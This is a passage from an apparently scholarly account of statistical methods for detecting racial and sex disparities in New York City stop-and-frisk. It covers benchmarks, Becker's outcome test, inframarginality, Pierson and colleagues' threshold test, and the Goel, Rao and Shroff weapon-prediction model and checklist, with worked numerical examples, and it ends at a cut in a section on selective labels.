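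Greg Ridgeway's RAND study, *Analysis of Racial Disparities* (2007), compared the 2006 stops with several benchmarks. Black people accounted for 53 percent of the stops, which was more than twice their share of residents, close to their share of arrests, and 20 to 30 percent below their share of the suspects whom crime victims and witnesses described to the police. Hispanic people were stopped 5 to 10 percent more often than the suspect descriptions would predict. By choosing a different benchmark, an analyst could therefore use the same year's stops to argue that police stopped black people far too often, about as often as expected, or too seldom.

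Suspect descriptions have the advantage of coming from the public, but they come mostly from violent crimes, in which the victim sees the offender, while police stop people on suspicion of many other offenses. The city's experts relied on this benchmark in the Floyd trial, and Scheindlin rejected it for a more basic reason. Nearly nine in ten stops led to no arrest or summons, so most of the people stopped had apparently done nothing wrong, and there is no reason to expect innocent people to have the same racial makeup as criminals. She reasoned that if the police were neutral, the innocent people they stopped should roughly resemble the people in the area. She preferred Fagan's analysis for the plaintiffs, which accounted for both local population and local crime. Her argument is persuasive against using suspect descriptions as the only benchmark, though innocent people who are out late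 near a crime scene may also differ from the precinct's residents.

Ridgeway then used other officers' stops as the benchmark instead of an outside population. For each of nearly 3,000 officers who had made many stops, he selected and weighted colleagues' stops to match the officer's own in place, time and assignment. If 80 percent of an officer's stops were of black people, compared with 60 percent of the matched stops, that officer would stand out. He flagged 15 officers, or about half a percent. Five had stopped a far higher proportion of black people than their colleagues had, and ten had stopped a far higher proportion of Hispanic people.

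This *internal benchmark* avoids guesswork about who is on the street, because the matched officers saw much the same people. It can identify unusual officers but not a practice that all the officers share. If everyone on a shift stops black teenagers on weak grounds, each officer's record will match the benchmark. Ridgeway's result is thus compatible with Scheindlin's later finding of a department-wide policy.

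The dispute over arrests continues with newer data. Denerstein reported that in 2021 and 2022 police stopped black people at 6.3 times the rate of white and other people, and arrested them at 5.87 times the rate. She described the two disparities as similar, but the margin of error on the first runs from 0.88 to 45, too wide to show that they match. Her block-group table also implies about 4,600 stops of white and other people over the two years, while her yearly counts add up to 2,848. Using the yearly counts, there were about 80 stops of black people for every 1,000 arrests of black people, compared with 49 for white and other people. That is a disparity of about 1.6 relative to arrests, where 1 would mean no disparity. Michael Rempel of John Jay College, who studies these records, told the Red Hook Star-Revue that the disparities in encounters with police stand out even beside those in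 arrests.

For decisions made after a stop, researchers can use the other people stopped as the benchmark. Denerstein's team compared black and Hispanic people with white and other people, matching them on the suspected crime, precinct, time and several other factors. In 2021 officers frisked 62.5 percent of the black people and 56 percent of the white and other people. By 2022 that gap was no longer statistically significant, but officers searched 45 percent of Hispanic people and 36.5 percent of white and other people. The team found no disparity in arrests or summonses in either year. The police department told CBS News that in many categories prior disparities had been "substantially reduced or entirely eliminated". Those categories concern how officers treat people they have already stopped, and Knox, Lowe and Mummolo showed that unjustified stops can mask bias in that treatment.

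### Disparities in encounters below the level of a stop

Under the How Many Stops Act, police have reported since July 2024 on people they approached but did not stop. The Thurgood Marshall Institute analyzed the first year of data, through June 2025. Officers reported 2.7 million encounters, 98 percent of them at Level 1, the lowest level. There were 96 Level 1 encounters for every stop.

| Encounter | Rate for black residents relative to white residents | Started by the officer |
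|---|---|---|
| Level 1, request for information | nearly 3 times | 20% |
| Level 2, inquiry on founded suspicion | nearly 18 times | 91% |
| Level 3, stop | 11 times | 51% |

The ratio of 11 for stops is not directly comparable with the monitor's 13, because the institute counted people recorded as Middle Eastern with white people, as the census does, and left Asian people out of the comparison group.

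The disparity is smallest where officers mostly respond to someone else's request and largest where they nearly always act on their own initiative. We would expect this pattern if officers' discretion drives the disparity. But the levels also differ in the suspicion they require, and all three ratios use residents as the benchmark. Some Level 2 encounters are stops that officers mislabeled, so the figures for Levels 2 and 3 partly describe the same kind of event.

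Level 1 encounters could serve as a rough benchmark, because they show whom police meet in ordinary work. Dividing 11 by 3 suggests that, relative to these encounters, police stop black people almost four times as often as white people. This benchmark is not neutral either, because officers choose some of the encounters, but it at least counts people who were in front of an officer, wherever they live.

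The institute also compared precincts and found that the overall encounter rate was 5 percent higher where the black share of residents was 10 percentage points higher. Where the white share was 10 points higher, the ratio of black to white encounter rates was higher by 2. In Brooklyn's 76th Precinct, for example, which includes Red Hook and Carroll Gardens, black people make up about 12 percent of residents and 38 percent of Level 1 encounters, according to the Red Hook Star-Revue. White people make up 59 percent of residents and 26 percent of those encounters.

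The institute interprets the pattern as a sign that officers may treat black people as out of place in white neighborhoods. Visitors could also explain it, because the rate divides encounters by the number of residents. If 1,000 black people live in a precinct and another 4,000 come there each day to work or shop, the rate is five times what it would be if visitors were counted. The published figures do not record where people live, so they do not show how much each explanation contributes.

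### Hit rates and what they can hide

The economist Gary Becker proposed the *outcome test*, which needs no benchmark population. It compares how often searches of each group succeed, rather than how often police search each group. Becker reasoned that if officers search everyone on equally strong evidence, they should find contraband on black and white people at the same rate. A lower hit rate for black people suggests that officers search them on weaker evidence. The test is appealing because the analyst does not have to know what the officer saw, since weak grounds will show up as failed searches.

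In the 4.4 million stops examined in the Floyd case, police seized weapons in 1.0 percent of stops of black people, 1.1 percent of stops of Hispanic people and 1.4 percent of stops of white people. They seized other contraband in 1.8, 1.7 and 2.3 percent of stops, respectively. By Becker's reasoning, the lower rates for black and Hispanic people imply that officers stopped them on weaker suspicion than white people.

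In *An Economic Analysis of Black-White Disparities*, Decio Coviello and Nicola Persico (2015) found no evidence that officers were biased against black people in deciding whom to stop. They counted a stop as productive if it ended in an arrest, and stops of white people were, if anything, slightly less productive than stops of black people.

Much of this disagreement stems from different definitions of a hit. Unlike the presence of a gun, an arrest depends on a police decision. The Floyd ruling reported that, among stops that led to an arrest or summons, officers were 30 percent more likely to arrest black people than white people suspected of the same crime. If arrests count as hits, this disparity raises the hit rate for black people even if stopping them uncovers no more crime. Goel, Rao and Shroff counted only weapons found, and saw much lower hit rates for black and Hispanic people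 than for white people.

The outcome test has a deeper flaw, which remains even when nobody disputes the hits. Suppose officers search anyone with at least a 10 percent chance of carrying a weapon, regardless of race. In one group, everyone above that threshold has a 12 percent chance, so the hit rate is 12 percent. In the other group, half of those above the threshold have a 12 percent chance and half have a 40 percent chance because they show some obvious sign of a weapon, so the hit rate is 26 percent. The outcome test would indicate discrimination against the first group, although the officers applied the same threshold to everyone.

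The flaw can also conceal real discrimination. Suppose officers search a third group at a threshold of only 5 percent. Half of those searched have a 6 percent chance of carrying a weapon and half have an 18 percent chance, so the hit rate is 12 percent, the same as for the first group. The test therefore detects no discrimination, even though officers searched some people in the third group on weaker evidence than they required to search anyone in the first.

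Hit rates can mislead as a test for discrimination because of a problem statisticians call *inframarginality*. Discrimination concerns the people an officer only just decides to search, but a hit rate averages over everyone searched, including people well above that threshold. Comparing hit rates gives the same result as comparing thresholds only if the groups have similar distributions of risk.

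Economists reply that people carry contraband less often when police are more likely to search them, an argument John Knowles, Persico and Petra Todd made in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (2001). If a recognizable group carried weapons 40 percent of the time, officers would concentrate on that group until carrying became too risky and the rate fell. Eventually everyone whom police search would carry contraband at the same rate, so the average hit rate would equal the rate at the margin. Coviello and Persico's analysis belongs to this tradition.

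The outcome test therefore depends on whether such an adjustment happens on New York's streets. The adjustment requires officers to know the risks fairly accurately and people who carry weapons to notice who gets searched. So few frisks turned up a weapon that an individual officer would learn very slowly which signs were worth acting on. This makes the adjustment hard to assume for these stops, and the same caution applies to recent figures. Denerstein found that officers recovered contraband from black people at a higher rate than from white and other people in 2021, and she took this as a hint that officers had searched black people on stronger evidence. However, a different spread of risk would produce the same result.

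### Inferring the threshold itself

Camelia Simoiu, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel developed the *threshold test* to avoid the problem of inframarginality. It combines the search rate and the hit rate, which the earlier methods use separately. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) made the test much faster and applied it to 2.7 million New York stops from 2008 to 2012.

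The test uses a simplified model of an officer's decision. After stopping someone, the officer uses everything visible, including nervousness and other cues not recorded on the form, to estimate the probability that the person has a weapon. The officer frisks the person if that probability exceeds a threshold. Among people frisked at an estimated probability of 20 percent, 20 percent have a weapon. The threshold and the *risk distribution*, the spread of probabilities among the people stopped, may both differ by race and precinct.

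An analyst can't see the thresholds or the probabilities, but a low threshold and a population more likely to carry weapons affect the records differently. In a group of 100 people, for example, 50 might have a 1 percent chance of carrying a weapon, 30 an 8 percent chance and 20 a 20 percent chance.

| Situation | People frisked | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10% | 20 | 20% |
| Threshold lowered to 5% | 50 | 12.8% |
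| Threshold of 10%, everyone's risk doubled | 50 | 25.6% |

In the last two rows, officers frisk 50 people instead of 20. The hit rate falls when officers lower the threshold, because the additional frisks are less likely to find anything, and rises when the people are riskier. A group that officers frisk often but with little success has therefore probably faced a low threshold.

In the model, the frisk rate is the share of the risk distribution above the threshold, and the hit rate is the average risk within that share. Each distribution is described by the share of people who carry weapons and how clearly their appearance and behavior set them apart from those who do not. Suppose 2 percent of people carry weapons and the signals are fairly clear (two standard deviations apart). With a threshold of 10 percent, officers frisk 4.3 percent of people and have a hit rate of 26 percent. If the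 threshold is 3 percent, they frisk 12.7 percent and the hit rate is 12 percent.

One precinct's data are not enough to work backward from the observed rates, because each racial group has two rates but three unknowns, the threshold and the two numbers that describe the distribution. The model therefore assumes that each of those two numbers is the sum, on a suitable scale, of a part that depends on race and a part that depends on the precinct. Three groups and 75 precincts then give 450 observed rates and 381 unknowns (225 thresholds and 156 parts of distributions). A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the observed rates and estimates how uncertain they are.

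That search used to take nearly two hours on the New York data. Pierson and colleagues cut the time to less than a minute by modeling the risk distributions with a family of curves that is easier to compute. The speed matters because checking the results properly means running the test dozens of times. The new thresholds correlated at 0.95 with those from the original curves, which is some evidence that the conclusion does not depend on the exact shape assumed.

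Within the same precinct, the thresholds for frisking black and Hispanic people were consistently lower than the threshold for white people. An excess of stops of black people on weak grounds makes simple frisk rates misleading, but the model can in principle account for this because it estimates each group's risk among the people stopped.

Pierson and colleagues then extended the test to the decision to stop someone. Because the records omit people whom officers did not stop, the researchers assumed that officers are equally likely to encounter any resident of a precinct, and used census data for the precinct's racial makeup. If half of a precinct's residents are black and 80 percent of its stops are of black people, officers stop black residents at four times the rate of others. Hit rates help to show whether the difference is due to higher risk or a lower threshold for stopping black residents.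 The analysis covered about 723,000 stops in which the officer suspected illegal possession of a weapon, so finding one is a fair measure of success.

| Group | Estimated threshold for a stop |
|---|---|
| White | 5.7–6.1% |
| Hispanic | 1.8–2.1% |
| Black | 0.8–1.2% |

On these estimates, officers stopped black people when the chance of finding a weapon was at least about 1 percent, but stopped white people only when it was at least about 6 percent. The ranges show how the estimates changed when the researchers varied the assumed white share of the people officers encountered from half the census figure to double it. They varied it because the version of the test for stops relies on census counts of residents, who may differ from the people officers encounter. The estimates barely changed, partly because the hit rates, which were much higher for white people, don't depend on the assumed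 population.

Other checks examined the simplified assumptions about officers. Real officers do not all share one threshold, so the researchers simulated frisks with thresholds that varied at random. The estimated thresholds fell as the variation grew, but the racial gap remained. Officers might also frisk more readily at night, when a larger share of the people they stop might be black. To check for such effects, the researchers ran the test separately by time of day, year, age and sex, and found lower thresholds for black and Hispanic people every time. When they replaced race with the day of the week, which should matter little to officers, they found little difference between days.

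These results are the strongest statistical evidence that officers applied a double standard in those years, but they do not show its cause. The model gives the same result for an officer who sincerely overestimates how many black men carry guns and one who is willing to stop black men on less evidence, because both stop black people at a lower true risk. The test also relies on the officer's own entry for the suspected crime. If officers sometimes wrote "weapon" to justify a stop they made for another reason, and did so more often for black people, some of the gap would reflect those pretexts rather than a lower threshold for suspecting a weapon.

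### Sex, and race and sex together

Based on the figures in the first table, police in 2011 stopped men at about 15 times the rate of women, and black residents at about 8 times the rate of white residents. Few people regard the sex disparity as proof of discrimination, because men commit far more violent crime. The police department defends its racial disparities with the same form of argument, and the benchmark needs the same scrutiny in both cases.

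In FBI arrest statistics, men account for about nine in ten arrests for weapons offenses. Using that share as the benchmark removes most of the gap between men and women in stops. But arrests depend on whom police search, so if officers rarely suspect women, they will rarely arrest them for carrying weapons. A better benchmark would come from outside the police. In the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs among high school students, boys are about three times as likely as girls to report having carried a weapon recently. If the same were true of everyone on New York's streets, a ratio of 15 men stopped for every woman would still be five times too high. However, the survey covers only students, and it counts knives and clubs as well as guns. An analyst would need a count of men and women on the street at the times and places of the stops, together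 with victims' descriptions of suspects for the same offenses.

Hit rates by sex are scarce in the literature, but newspaper figures allow a rough calculation for 2011. Ruderman (2012) reported in the New York Times, in *For Women in Street Stops, Deeper Humiliation*, that police had stopped 46,784 women, frisked nearly 16,000 of them and found 59 guns. Across all stops that year, police frisked about 56 percent of the people they stopped and found 780 guns. Subtracting the figures for women from those for all stops gives approximate figures for men.

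| 2011 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 46,784 | about 639,000 |
| Frisked | about 16,000 (34%) | about 366,000 (57%) |
| Guns found | 59 | about 721 |
| Guns per 10,000 stops | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| Guns per 1,000 frisks | 3.7 | 2.0 |

Stops of women and men turned up guns at nearly the same rate, and the small difference could easily be chance because officers found only 59 guns on women. Taken at face value, this suggests that officers required about as much suspicion to stop a man as a woman. Officers frisked women much less often than men, but those frisks turned up guns at nearly twice the rate, which suggests that officers wanted stronger grounds before frisking a woman. Inframarginality is a serious concern here, though, because if officers frisk women mainly when the signs are obvious, the average hit rate is a poor guide to borderline cases. Nobody appears to have published threshold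 estimates that compare the sexes. Pierson and colleagues ran their test separately for men and women only to check the racial gap, which held within each sex. They noted that sex, like race, is generally not considered a valid reason to change the threshold for a frisk.

Looking at race and sex separately understates how concentrated the stops are. The monitor's audit of 603 stops by specialized units in 2025 included 551 stops of black or Hispanic people, and Denerstein reported that 532 of those people were men. Black and Hispanic men thus made up 88 percent of the people stopped in the audit, though this figure does not describe the whole department.

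An NYCLU review covered by The Root found that black and Latino males aged 14 to 24 made up 38 percent of recorded stops from 2014 to 2017 but 5 percent of the city's population, so police stopped them at almost 12 times the rate of everyone else. The NYCLU also counted more than 900,000 stops of black people aged 18 to 24 between 2003 and 2022, nearly twice the number for white people of all ages. Officers frisked black and Latino people aged 15 to 24 in about 60 percent of stops and white people of that age in 44 percent, although they arrested the two groups at almost the same rate.

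To separate the effects of race and sex, an analyst has to hold one of them fixed, for example by comparing black men with white men to measure the racial disparity, or with black women to measure the sex disparity. The citywide ratio of stops between black and white residents describes neither sex well, because it combines black men with black women, whom police stop much less often.

The lawsuits help explain why researchers have given sex so little attention. Daniels and Floyd both concerned race, so the experts, the court and later the monitor measured disparities by race. The "right people" in Scheindlin's ruling were young black and Hispanic *men*, but her finding of unequal treatment addressed only their race. Under the Constitution, courts also apply a less demanding test when a government distinguishes by sex than when it distinguishes by race.

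A threshold test by race, sex and precinct would have very little data in a year like 2021. If women made up a tenth of that year's 8,947 stops, there would be about 12 women per precinct, before any division by race, and hardly any of them would have had a weapon. For lower-level encounters, the Thurgood Marshall Institute noted that the published tables do not break down the data by race and gender together. The yearly stop files do record both for every person, and for the peak years they include tens of thousands of women, so disparities by race and sex together can be studied for at least that period.

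## Predicting whether a stop will find a weapon

The threshold test estimates how much suspicion officers required before stopping members of a group, not how strong the grounds were for any one stop. *Precinct or Prejudice?* (Goel, Rao and Shroff, 2016) uses a classifier to measure the grounds for individual stops. For each of nearly 300,000 stops, the classifier estimates the chance that the officer would find a weapon, using only what the officer could have known beforehand. The paper uses these estimates to examine how officers behaved, and then to identify which stops the police could have skipped.

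### Choosing the stops and the label

The files record 2.9 million stops from 2008 to 2012, for 113 categories of suspected crime. Goel and colleagues kept only the 760,502 stops for suspected criminal possession of a weapon, the most common category. Mixing crimes could have created a racial gap in hit rates even if officers treated everyone suspected of the same crime alike. Drug stops had higher hit rates than most others, and a larger share of the people stopped were white, so pooling all stops would raise the hit rate for white people.

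The label is whether the officer found a weapon on the person. Arrest is a less suitable label because it may have nothing to do with the original suspicion, as when an officer looking for a gun finds marijuana. Arrests also depend on officers' choices, and officers did not arrest everyone they found with a weapon.

The label still depends on whether the officer looked for a weapon, and officers frisked people in 56 percent of all stops in these years. If someone carried a knife and nobody looked for it, the form shows no weapon. Since officers frisked young white people less often than young black and Latino people, the files may miss a larger share of the weapons that white people carried. If so, the true hit rates for white people were even higher than the ones below.

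### Features available before the stop

Goel and colleagues gave their model the person's sex, race, age, height, weight and build, the date and time, the precinct, and whether the stop took place indoors, in public housing or on public transit. They also included whether the officer was in uniform or responding to a radio call, how long the officer had watched the person, and the reasons the officer ticked on the form.

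Officers can only guess a stranger's age, height and weight before a stop. To see whether this mattered, the researchers assumed typical errors of 5 years, 2 inches and 10 pounds. The estimated chance of finding a weapon changed by an average of only 0.1 percentage points.

The model also includes a *local hit rate*, which describes how often weapon stops near a given spot had succeeded in the previous year. Nearer stops count for more:

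local hit rate = Σ yᵢ exp(−dᵢ²/2) ÷ Σ exp(−dᵢ²/2)

Both sums include all of the previous year's weapon stops. For stop i, yᵢ is 1 if the officer found a weapon and 0 otherwise, and dᵢ is the distance from the spot in kilometers. A stop's weight is 1 on the same corner, 0.61 at one kilometer, and 0.01 at three kilometers.

For example, if police find 1 weapon in 100 stops beside a subway entrance and 10 in another 100 stops two kilometers away, the overall hit rate is 5.5 percent. At the entrance, each distant stop has a weight of only 0.135, so the local hit rate is (1 + 1.35) ÷ (100 + 13.5), or 2.1 percent.

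A low local hit rate can mean that few people nearby carry weapons, or that officers there stop people on little evidence. The researchers used the previous year's rate so that the model would not use outcomes not yet known at the time of the stop.

### Fitting and testing the model

The classifier is a *logistic regression*, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. If p is the chance of finding a weapon, the model is:

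log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = Σ αₖxₖ + Σ βₖₗxₖxₗ

Each x is a feature, and the α and β values are the weights that the algorithm sets. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. A total of −4.6 corresponds to a 1 percent chance, and −3.5 to about 3 percent.

The second sum covers *pairwise interactions*, which let the effect of one feature depend on another. Ticking "suspicious object" adds 0.36 to the total. It adds another 0.38 if the person is male, and another 0.44 if the stop takes place outside public housing and transit. Together these three terms more than triple the odds of a weapon. "Suspicious clothing" in the 69th Precinct has an interaction weight of −1.30, which by itself cuts the odds by nearly three quarters. Goel and colleagues caution against reading much into individual weights, because their fitting method can distort them.

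The model has 7,705 variables, including the interactions, which is enough to fit many chance patterns in the training data. To limit this, the researchers ran through the stops only once, adjusting the weights slightly after each one, instead of continuing until the fit was as close as possible. The result depends on the order of the stops, so they repeated the process with 100 random orders and averaged the results.

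They trained the model on 301,513 stops from 2009 and 2010, using the 2008 stops only to calculate local hit rates. They then tested it on 288,158 stops from 2011 and 2012. Testing on later years is closer to real use than testing on a random part of the same years, because a police department would have to apply the model to future stops.

The share of correct predictions would be a useless measure here. Only about 3 percent of the test stops found a weapon, so a program that always predicted "no weapon" would be right about 97 percent of the time. The researchers instead report an AUC, or area under the curve, of 83 percent. *Combatting Police Discrimination in the Age of Big Data* (Goel, Perelman and colleagues, 2017), a law review article, explains that if one stop that found a weapon and one that did not are chosen at random, the model gives the successful stop the higher score 83 percent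 of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The AUC shows only that the model ranks stops well. To claim that a stop had less than a 1 percent chance of success, the researchers also needed the model's percentages to be right, a property called *calibration*. The model estimated a 5 percent chance for 7,310 stops, and officers found weapons in 367 of them, or 5.0 percent. The estimates also matched the actual hit rates when the researchers grouped stops by age, race, sex or precinct. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached the same AUC and gave similar results.

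### Stops with little chance of success

In 43 percent of the test stops, the chance of finding a weapon was at most 1 percent, and in 19 percent it was below half a percent. Stops of black and Hispanic people were more likely to have a low chance of finding one.

| Weapon stops, 2011–2012 | Share of stops | Hit rate | Stops with less than a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 61% | 2.5% | 49% |
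| Hispanic | 30% | 3.6% | 34% |
| White | 4% | 11% | 19% |

From 2008 to 2012, officers found a knife in 77 percent of the stops that turned up a weapon and a gun in 12 percent. Goel and colleagues trained a separate model to predict guns alone. For 95 percent of the test stops, it estimated the chance of finding a gun at less than 1 percent.

The racial pattern for guns may also differ from the pattern for all weapons. *Stop and Frisk Around the Country* (Abrams and Goonetilleke, 2025) compared 16 US cities between 2019 and 2023. In New York and several other cities, frisks of black and white pedestrians found contraband of any kind at fairly similar rates, but frisks of black pedestrians found guns more often. These findings do not contradict the table, because they concern frisks and come from a period with far fewer stops. But they make it risky to apply the table's hit rates to guns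 or to the present.

Courts have set no percentage for reasonable suspicion, so the model cannot settle whether these stops were lawful. Goel and colleagues think it would be too lenient to accept a 1 percent chance of finding a weapon just because it is well above the rate at which New Yorkers carry illegal weapons, since an officer must suspect the particular person of a crime. The 2017 article looks to court rulings for guidance. The Supreme Court has upheld a sobriety checkpoint with a hit rate of 1.6 percent and an immigration checkpoint with a hit rate of 0.1 percent, but it stressed that such stops are a minor intrusion. Justice Antonin Scalia once suggested that a traffic violation could justify suspicion of drunk driving only if at least 1 in 20 drivers who committed it were drunk.

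The article also applies the model to Devin Almonor, a 13-year-old whom police stopped in Harlem in 2010. He fit a description and had made "furtive movements". The model gives a 3 percent chance that he had a weapon, and Scheindlin ruled the stop unreasonable. If 3 percent is too low to justify a stop, about 80 percent of the weapon stops in 2011 and 2012 were also unreasonable. That inference from one case is shaky, because Scheindlin weighed testimony about the encounter and did not rule on a probability.

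Officers may also have noticed things the form does not record. Goel and colleagues concede that the model might then overstate the number of weak stops. But they argue that the department designed the form to capture what it considers important, and that officers have a legal incentive to record their grounds. The 2017 article adds that a department can revise a form it finds inadequate.

Missing information could also make the model *understate* the number of weak stops. If 1,000 stops look identical on the form and 20 of them found a weapon, the model gives each a 2 percent chance. But if officers saw something unrecorded in 100 of these stops, and all 20 weapons came from those, the true chance was 20 percent in those 100 and close to zero in the other 900. The model would still count none of the stops as below 1 percent.

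### Separating place from race

In the test data, stops of white people found a weapon about 4.5 times as often as stops of black people. Officers may have required less evidence to stop a black person, less evidence to stop anyone in the places where most stops of black people happened, or both.

| | Stops of black people | Weapons found | Stops of white people | Weapons found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
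| Public housing | 800 | 8 (1%) | 50 | 1 (2%) |
| Subway | 200 | 20 (10%) | 150 | 30 (20%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 28 (2.8%) | 200 | 31 (15.5%) |

In each place, the hit rate for white people is twice the rate for black people. When the places are combined, it is 5.5 times as high, because most stops of black people took place in public housing, where few stops of either group found a weapon.

Goel and colleagues divided each of New York's 77 precincts into public housing, transit and everywhere else. The hit rate, or share of stops that found a weapon, ranged from under 1 percent in some public housing to over 30 percent on transit in certain precincts. Citywide, the hit rate for white people was 4.5 times the rate for black people. Within these areas the ratio averaged 2.0, so location accounted for much of the citywide difference.

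The remaining gap could reflect other circumstances, such as the time of day or the ages of the people stopped. To account for these, the researchers took the 178,742 test stops of black people with complete records, changed the race to white, left everything else unchanged and ran the model again. The average predicted chance of finding a weapon rose from 2.5 to 3.8 percent. Stops of white people in the same circumstances would therefore have found a weapon about one and a half times as often, which suggests that officers stopped black people on weaker evidence. The gap appeared in nearly every area.

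The same method can directly compare race and place. Police stopped 42,941 black people in public housing during the test years and found a weapon in about 1 percent of these stops. Changing the race in these records to white raises the estimate to 1.3 percent. Keeping the race the same but moving the stops to the street in the same precinct raises it to 2 percent. Police practice in public housing helps explain the difference. Training materials that came to light in another lawsuit instructed officers to question people in these buildings without reasonable suspicion of trespassing.

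This analysis refines the outcome test but has the same weakness: the distribution of risk may differ by race even among people who look alike on the form. Pierson and colleagues also found lower thresholds for black and Hispanic people with their threshold test, which allows for such differences, and this strengthens the conclusion. Neither analysis shows the officers' motives.

The location effect may also be unfair. Different standards in different places can be legal, because a precinct may set a stricter standard than the law requires. But the lowest standards mostly affected black and Hispanic neighborhoods, and the 2017 article argues that a department with such a policy should have explained and justified it.

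### Making fewer stops

Goel and colleagues then turned the model into a rule for officers. Under the rule, an officer may stop someone only if two conditions hold:

1. The officer would have stopped the person anyway.
2. The model puts the chance of a weapon at or above a threshold chosen by the city or the department.

To test the rule, the researchers ranked the 2011 and 2012 stops by their estimated chance of finding a weapon, from highest to lowest, and counted the weapons officers had found. The top 6 percent of stops yielded half of the weapons, and the top 58 percent yielded 90 percent.

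About a quarter of the stops in the top 6 percent found a weapon, compared with 1.6 percent of the rest and 3 percent overall. The police could have skipped about 121,000 stops over the two years and still found 90 percent of the weapons, missing roughly 900, mostly knives. The results for guns are slightly weaker. Using the gun model, the police would have needed to make the top 12 percent of stops to find most of the guns.

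The rule would also have changed who was stopped. Black people made up 61 percent of all test stops but 44 percent of the top tenth. The researchers set no racial target. The share fell because so many of the stops least likely to find a weapon involved black people.

In the last four months of 2013, after the Floyd ruling, officers made 3,985 weapon stops, 88 percent fewer than in the same months of 2012. The hit rate rose from 3 to 11 percent, so officers found over 400 weapons, compared with about 1,000 a year earlier. They had evidently given up many of the stops that were less likely to find a weapon, without using a model. Goel and colleagues estimated that if their model had chosen the same number of stops, the hit rate would have been 17 percent.

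Abrams and Goonetilleke similarly found that hit rates for guns rose between 2019 and 2023 in almost all the cities with suitable data, as the number of frisks fell. They do not treat this as proof that officers became more selective, because gun ownership also grew during the pandemic.

### A checklist for officers

An officer on the street cannot calculate thousands of terms, and police departments are unlikely to adopt a model they cannot understand. Goel and colleagues therefore fitted a smaller model that used only the precinct, the type of location and 18 of the reasons on the form. They did not allow any reason to lower the estimate. Thirteen reasons, including "furtive movements", received a weight of zero. The researchers rounded the other five weights to whole numbers, which eliminated "witness report" and "ongoing investigation" and left three reasons.

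| Reason for the stop | Points | Weight before rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious object | 3 | 2.6 |
| Sights and sounds of criminal activity | 1 | 0.8 |
| Suspicious bulge | 1 | 0.6 |

The officer adds up the points and makes the stop only if the total reaches the threshold for the area:

area threshold = citywide cutoff − precinct weight − location weight

Suppose the citywide cutoff is 1, the precinct's weight is −1.5 and the weight for public housing is −0.5. The threshold in that precinct's public housing is 1 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 3. An officer there sees a man with a bulge at his waist who changes direction and keeps looking around. The bulge scores 1 point and the other behavior scores nothing, so the officer should let him pass. If the man were also carrying a suspicious object, he would score 4 and the officer could stop him. On the subway in another precinct, where the precinct and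 subway weights are both 0.5, the threshold would be 0 and the officer could stop the man for the bulge alone.

The thresholds that Goel and colleagues calculated for New York were generally highest in high-crime neighborhoods with mostly minority residents, and zero in many areas, particularly in lower Manhattan. Thresholds were high in those high-crime neighborhoods because stops there rarely found a weapon. Officers there may have been quicker to call an object suspicious, so the same tick on the form was weaker evidence. A version with one threshold for the whole city performed considerably worse.

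The checklist performed nearly as well as the full model. It found half of the weapons with 8 percent of the stops, compared with 6 percent for the full model, and 90 percent of the weapons with 66 percent of the stops, compared with 58 percent. Black people made up 49 percent of the highest-scoring tenth of stops. In the law review article, which calls the checklist total a "Terry score", Goel and colleagues suggest that commanders could use such results to discourage categories of weak stops, such as those for furtive movements in Brownsville, Brooklyn. They stress that they are not urging the NYPD to base individual stops on the scores.

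### Limits of the stopping rule

Both the full model and the checklist rely on reasons that officers write down after the stop, which can make a worthless clue look useful. Suppose 40 of 1,000 people stopped have a weapon, and officers notice a bulge on 10 percent of those with a weapon and 10 percent of those without. Of the 100 people with a bulge, 4 are armed, the same 4 percent as in the whole group, so the bulge is no help in predicting who has a weapon. Now suppose officers who find a weapon without having noticed a bulge tick the box half the time anyway. The records will show 118 people with a bulge, of whom 22, or 19 percent, were armed. Testing the model on later years would not expose the problem if officers kept filling in forms the same way.

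The 2017 article reports no sign of widespread manipulation. Most stops for suspected weapon possession found nothing, and stops for other crimes often did find a weapon, so officers were not choosing the suspected crime to fit the result. This is reasonable evidence about the suspected crime but weak evidence about the ticked reasons, which the checklist uses. The article acknowledges that officers might have favored "suspicious bulge" after finding a weapon and "furtive movements" after finding none. In Almonor's case, the computerized form completed the next day listed a suspicious bulge that was not on the original form, and the officer later testified that he had not seen one. The strongest item, "suspicious object", is especially open to doubt because an officer who has just found a knife can easily describe it as the object that prompted the stop.

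Officers might also change how they fill in the form once points depend on it. In a companion paper, *Personalized Risk Assessments in the Criminal Justice System*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) acknowledge that officers do not always record their reasons accurately and that people may learn to game a fixed rule. Someone carrying a gun could take more care to hide the bulge. The researchers expect a department would have to refit the model regularly.

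The rule treats a stop that finds nothing as a waste, but police may make such stops to deter people from carrying weapons or to gather information. Goel and colleagues accept that such stops could reduce violence. They argue that it is still fair to ask how likely a weapon was, because officers gave weapon possession as their reason for these stops. Like Scheindlin, they also point out that an effective practice can still be illegal. The 2017 article adds that deterring crime cannot justify stopping someone without suspecting that particular person.

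These replies address the law but leave open whether fewer stops would lead to more crime. *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?* (Abrams, Fang and Goonetilleke, 2023) examines a period when stops fell dramatically and finds evidence that stops do not reduce crime, at least in the short run. *Identifying and Measuring Excessive and Discriminatory Policing*, by Chohlas-Wood, Gerchick and colleagues, weighs the harms and benefits of stops and concludes that those in New York and Nashville had not achieved their stated public-safety goals. A short-run study could still miss a slow change in how many people carry weapons.

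The model was also trained only on people whom officers chose to stop, so the rule keeps the officer's judgment as its first condition. Among the people stopped, a suspicious object was a strong sign of a weapon. But officers also see carpenters with tool belts and cooks carrying knives to work, and let most of them pass. If a camera system gave 3 points to everyone with such an object, it would flag many people whose chance of carrying an illegal weapon is far lower than the model's estimate. The stop records could not reveal this error because they contain no outcomes for people whom officers let pass.

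## Choosing what the model learns to predict

The stop files give an outcome only for people an officer chose to stop, and a reliable outcome only for those the officer also searched. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, describes this difficulty. Its main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them.

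An analyst who wants to predict contraband from such data has three options. The first is to train only on people officers searched, with "contraband found" as the label. The second is to predict whether someone was searched, which is known for everyone in the data. The third is to include everyone and count unsearched people as carrying no contraband.

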